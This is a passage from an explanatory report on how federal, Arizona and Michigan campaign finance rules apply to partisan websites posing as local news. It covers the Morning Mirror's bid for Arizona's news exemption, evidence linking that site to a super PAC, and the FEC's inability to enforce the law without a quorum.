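Bot Mutiny doesn't mention any sponsor notices. The sites almost certainly had no adequate ones, because an adequate notice would have named the payer, and NPR could not find out who ran the network. Leaving them out broke federal rules if a super PAC was behind the network, but none of the rules described here if a volunteer was.

The consultant's case depends on more unknown facts than the others. One is whether the donor paid for particular sites or gave money to the consultant's company and let it make the decisions. If the company made the decisions, it might be the one that has to report. *CREW v. FEC*, a court decision discussed in the FEC's *Independent expenditure reporting guidance for persons other than political committees*, broadened what such filers have to reveal about their donors, so a report could name the funder as well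 as the company.

It is also unclear whether any campaign helped plan the sites. If one did, the donor's payment might count as a contribution to that campaign and be subject to a legal limit. JoAnna Mendoza's denial is evidence against campaign involvement only in her own race.

None of these rules prohibits a political group from calling its website a newspaper. A super PAC could have kept the Beacon's name and one-sided articles if it had added a proper notice. The notice would have met the FEC's rule and DiResta's request for disclosure of funding, but it would not have addressed her objection to posing as a news outlet.

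### The Morning Mirror's request for the news exemption

In Arizona, the Morning Mirror presented itself as a local news aggregator, which shows how a lookalike site might claim to be part of the press. Its owner, Star Spangled Media, was also behind the Main Street Sentinel, the left-wing site from 2022.

In May 2024 the company's lawyers asked Arizona's Citizens Clean Elections Commission to confirm that the state's Voters' Right to Know Act did not apply to their client, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2024). The act requires disclosure of who funds campaign media. The lawyers argued that the company's sole business was publishing news and commentary, that it had editorial control over its articles, and that no candidate, party or political action committee owned or funded it.

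The commission applied a test borrowed from the FEC. It accepted that the Morning Mirror was a news entity and, relying on the company's statements, that no party, committee or candidate owned or controlled it. But the commission also had to decide whether the site was acting as a news outlet when it published political articles. The Morning Mirror had published very little, disclosed nothing about its editorial process and seemed to build many political articles from campaign material. The commission could not tell whether those articles went through the same process as the others, so it declined to grant the exemption. It also did not rule that the company had to disclose its funding, because it said it would need more facts to decide that.

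The Tow Center then found evidence linking the Morning Mirror to Forward Majority, a Democratic super PAC. The site's advertising agency had left draft ads on publicly accessible web pages, and 22 of the ads contained images with file names beginning "FwdMaj." The site had advertised articles about candidates in 34 state legislative districts, 29 of which were on the super PAC's target list. Of 53 draft ads that matched articles on the site, 46 were posted before the articles. That order suggests the advertising campaign determined what the site published.

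The evidence doesn't prove that Forward Majority owned or funded the Morning Mirror, and neither the super PAC nor the agency responded to questions. But the evidence does show the weakness of relying on a company's own account of who is behind it.

The Beacon, which had only stories about McCann, would have had a harder time meeting Arizona's test than the Morning Mirror. The Morning Mirror had articles about a solar eclipse, tennis and a flower festival, which a regulator could compare with its political coverage.

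The commission's decision may have affected where the Morning Mirror advertised. By August 20, 2024, Star Spangled Media had spent $88,938 on 90 Meta ads for articles about candidates in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It had bought none for articles about Arizona candidates, even though ten of Forward Majority's 41 target districts were there. The risk of having to disclose its funding is a plausible reason, but the company might have had others.

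### State and local candidates

Federal law overrides most state campaign finance rules in races for Congress, so Arizona's act probably wouldn't apply to the sites promoting Mendoza, who was running for a US House seat in Arizona. It could apply if the network also promoted candidates for Arizona offices, though Bot Mutiny names none.

Even then, the network might have cost too little for the act to apply. The version voters approved in 2022 covers people who spend more than $50,000 on media in statewide campaigns or $25,000 in other campaigns. A network that cost $2,000 would be far below either amount unless it belonged to a larger operation.

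Michigan law is more relevant because the Wolverine State Report covered city council candidates there. The state's Campaign Finance Act has traditionally required people other than committees to report independent spending on candidates once it exceeds $100 in a year. That threshold is lower than the federal one, but a single $54 website would still fall below it. The act also requires printed campaign material to carry the payer's name and address, though it is less clear whether this applies to a website that looks like a news outlet.

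### Enforcement without a quorum

The FEC could not have penalized the operator before the election. Enforcement actions need the approval of four of its six commissioners, and it has had fewer than four since spring 2025. By the fall of 2026 it had only two, both Democrats. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* reported that two members of Congress, one from each party, had sent the commission a request about artificial intelligence in July, but without a quorum it could not have written new rules in response.

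The Federal Election Commission also could not issue advisory opinions in September 2026. Star Spangled Media had been able to ask Arizona's regulator how the law applied to its site, but the commission could not have answered an operator with the same question about federal law.

The number of unresolved FEC enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026). A suspected hack also disrupted the FEC's electronic filing system days before the election, when reports of late spending were most useful to voters.

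The law stayed in force while the FEC lacked a quorum. Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, explains that the FEC can enforce it after regaining a quorum, and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases in the meantime. The FEC generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so it may be able to bring a case about the sites' launch until September 2031.

On December 1 a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance two Republican FEC nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was expected to vote on the evening of December 7 and seemed likely to confirm them (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). That would give the FEC four commissioners, two from each party, and all four would have to agree before it could take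 action over a network that mostly promoted Democrats.
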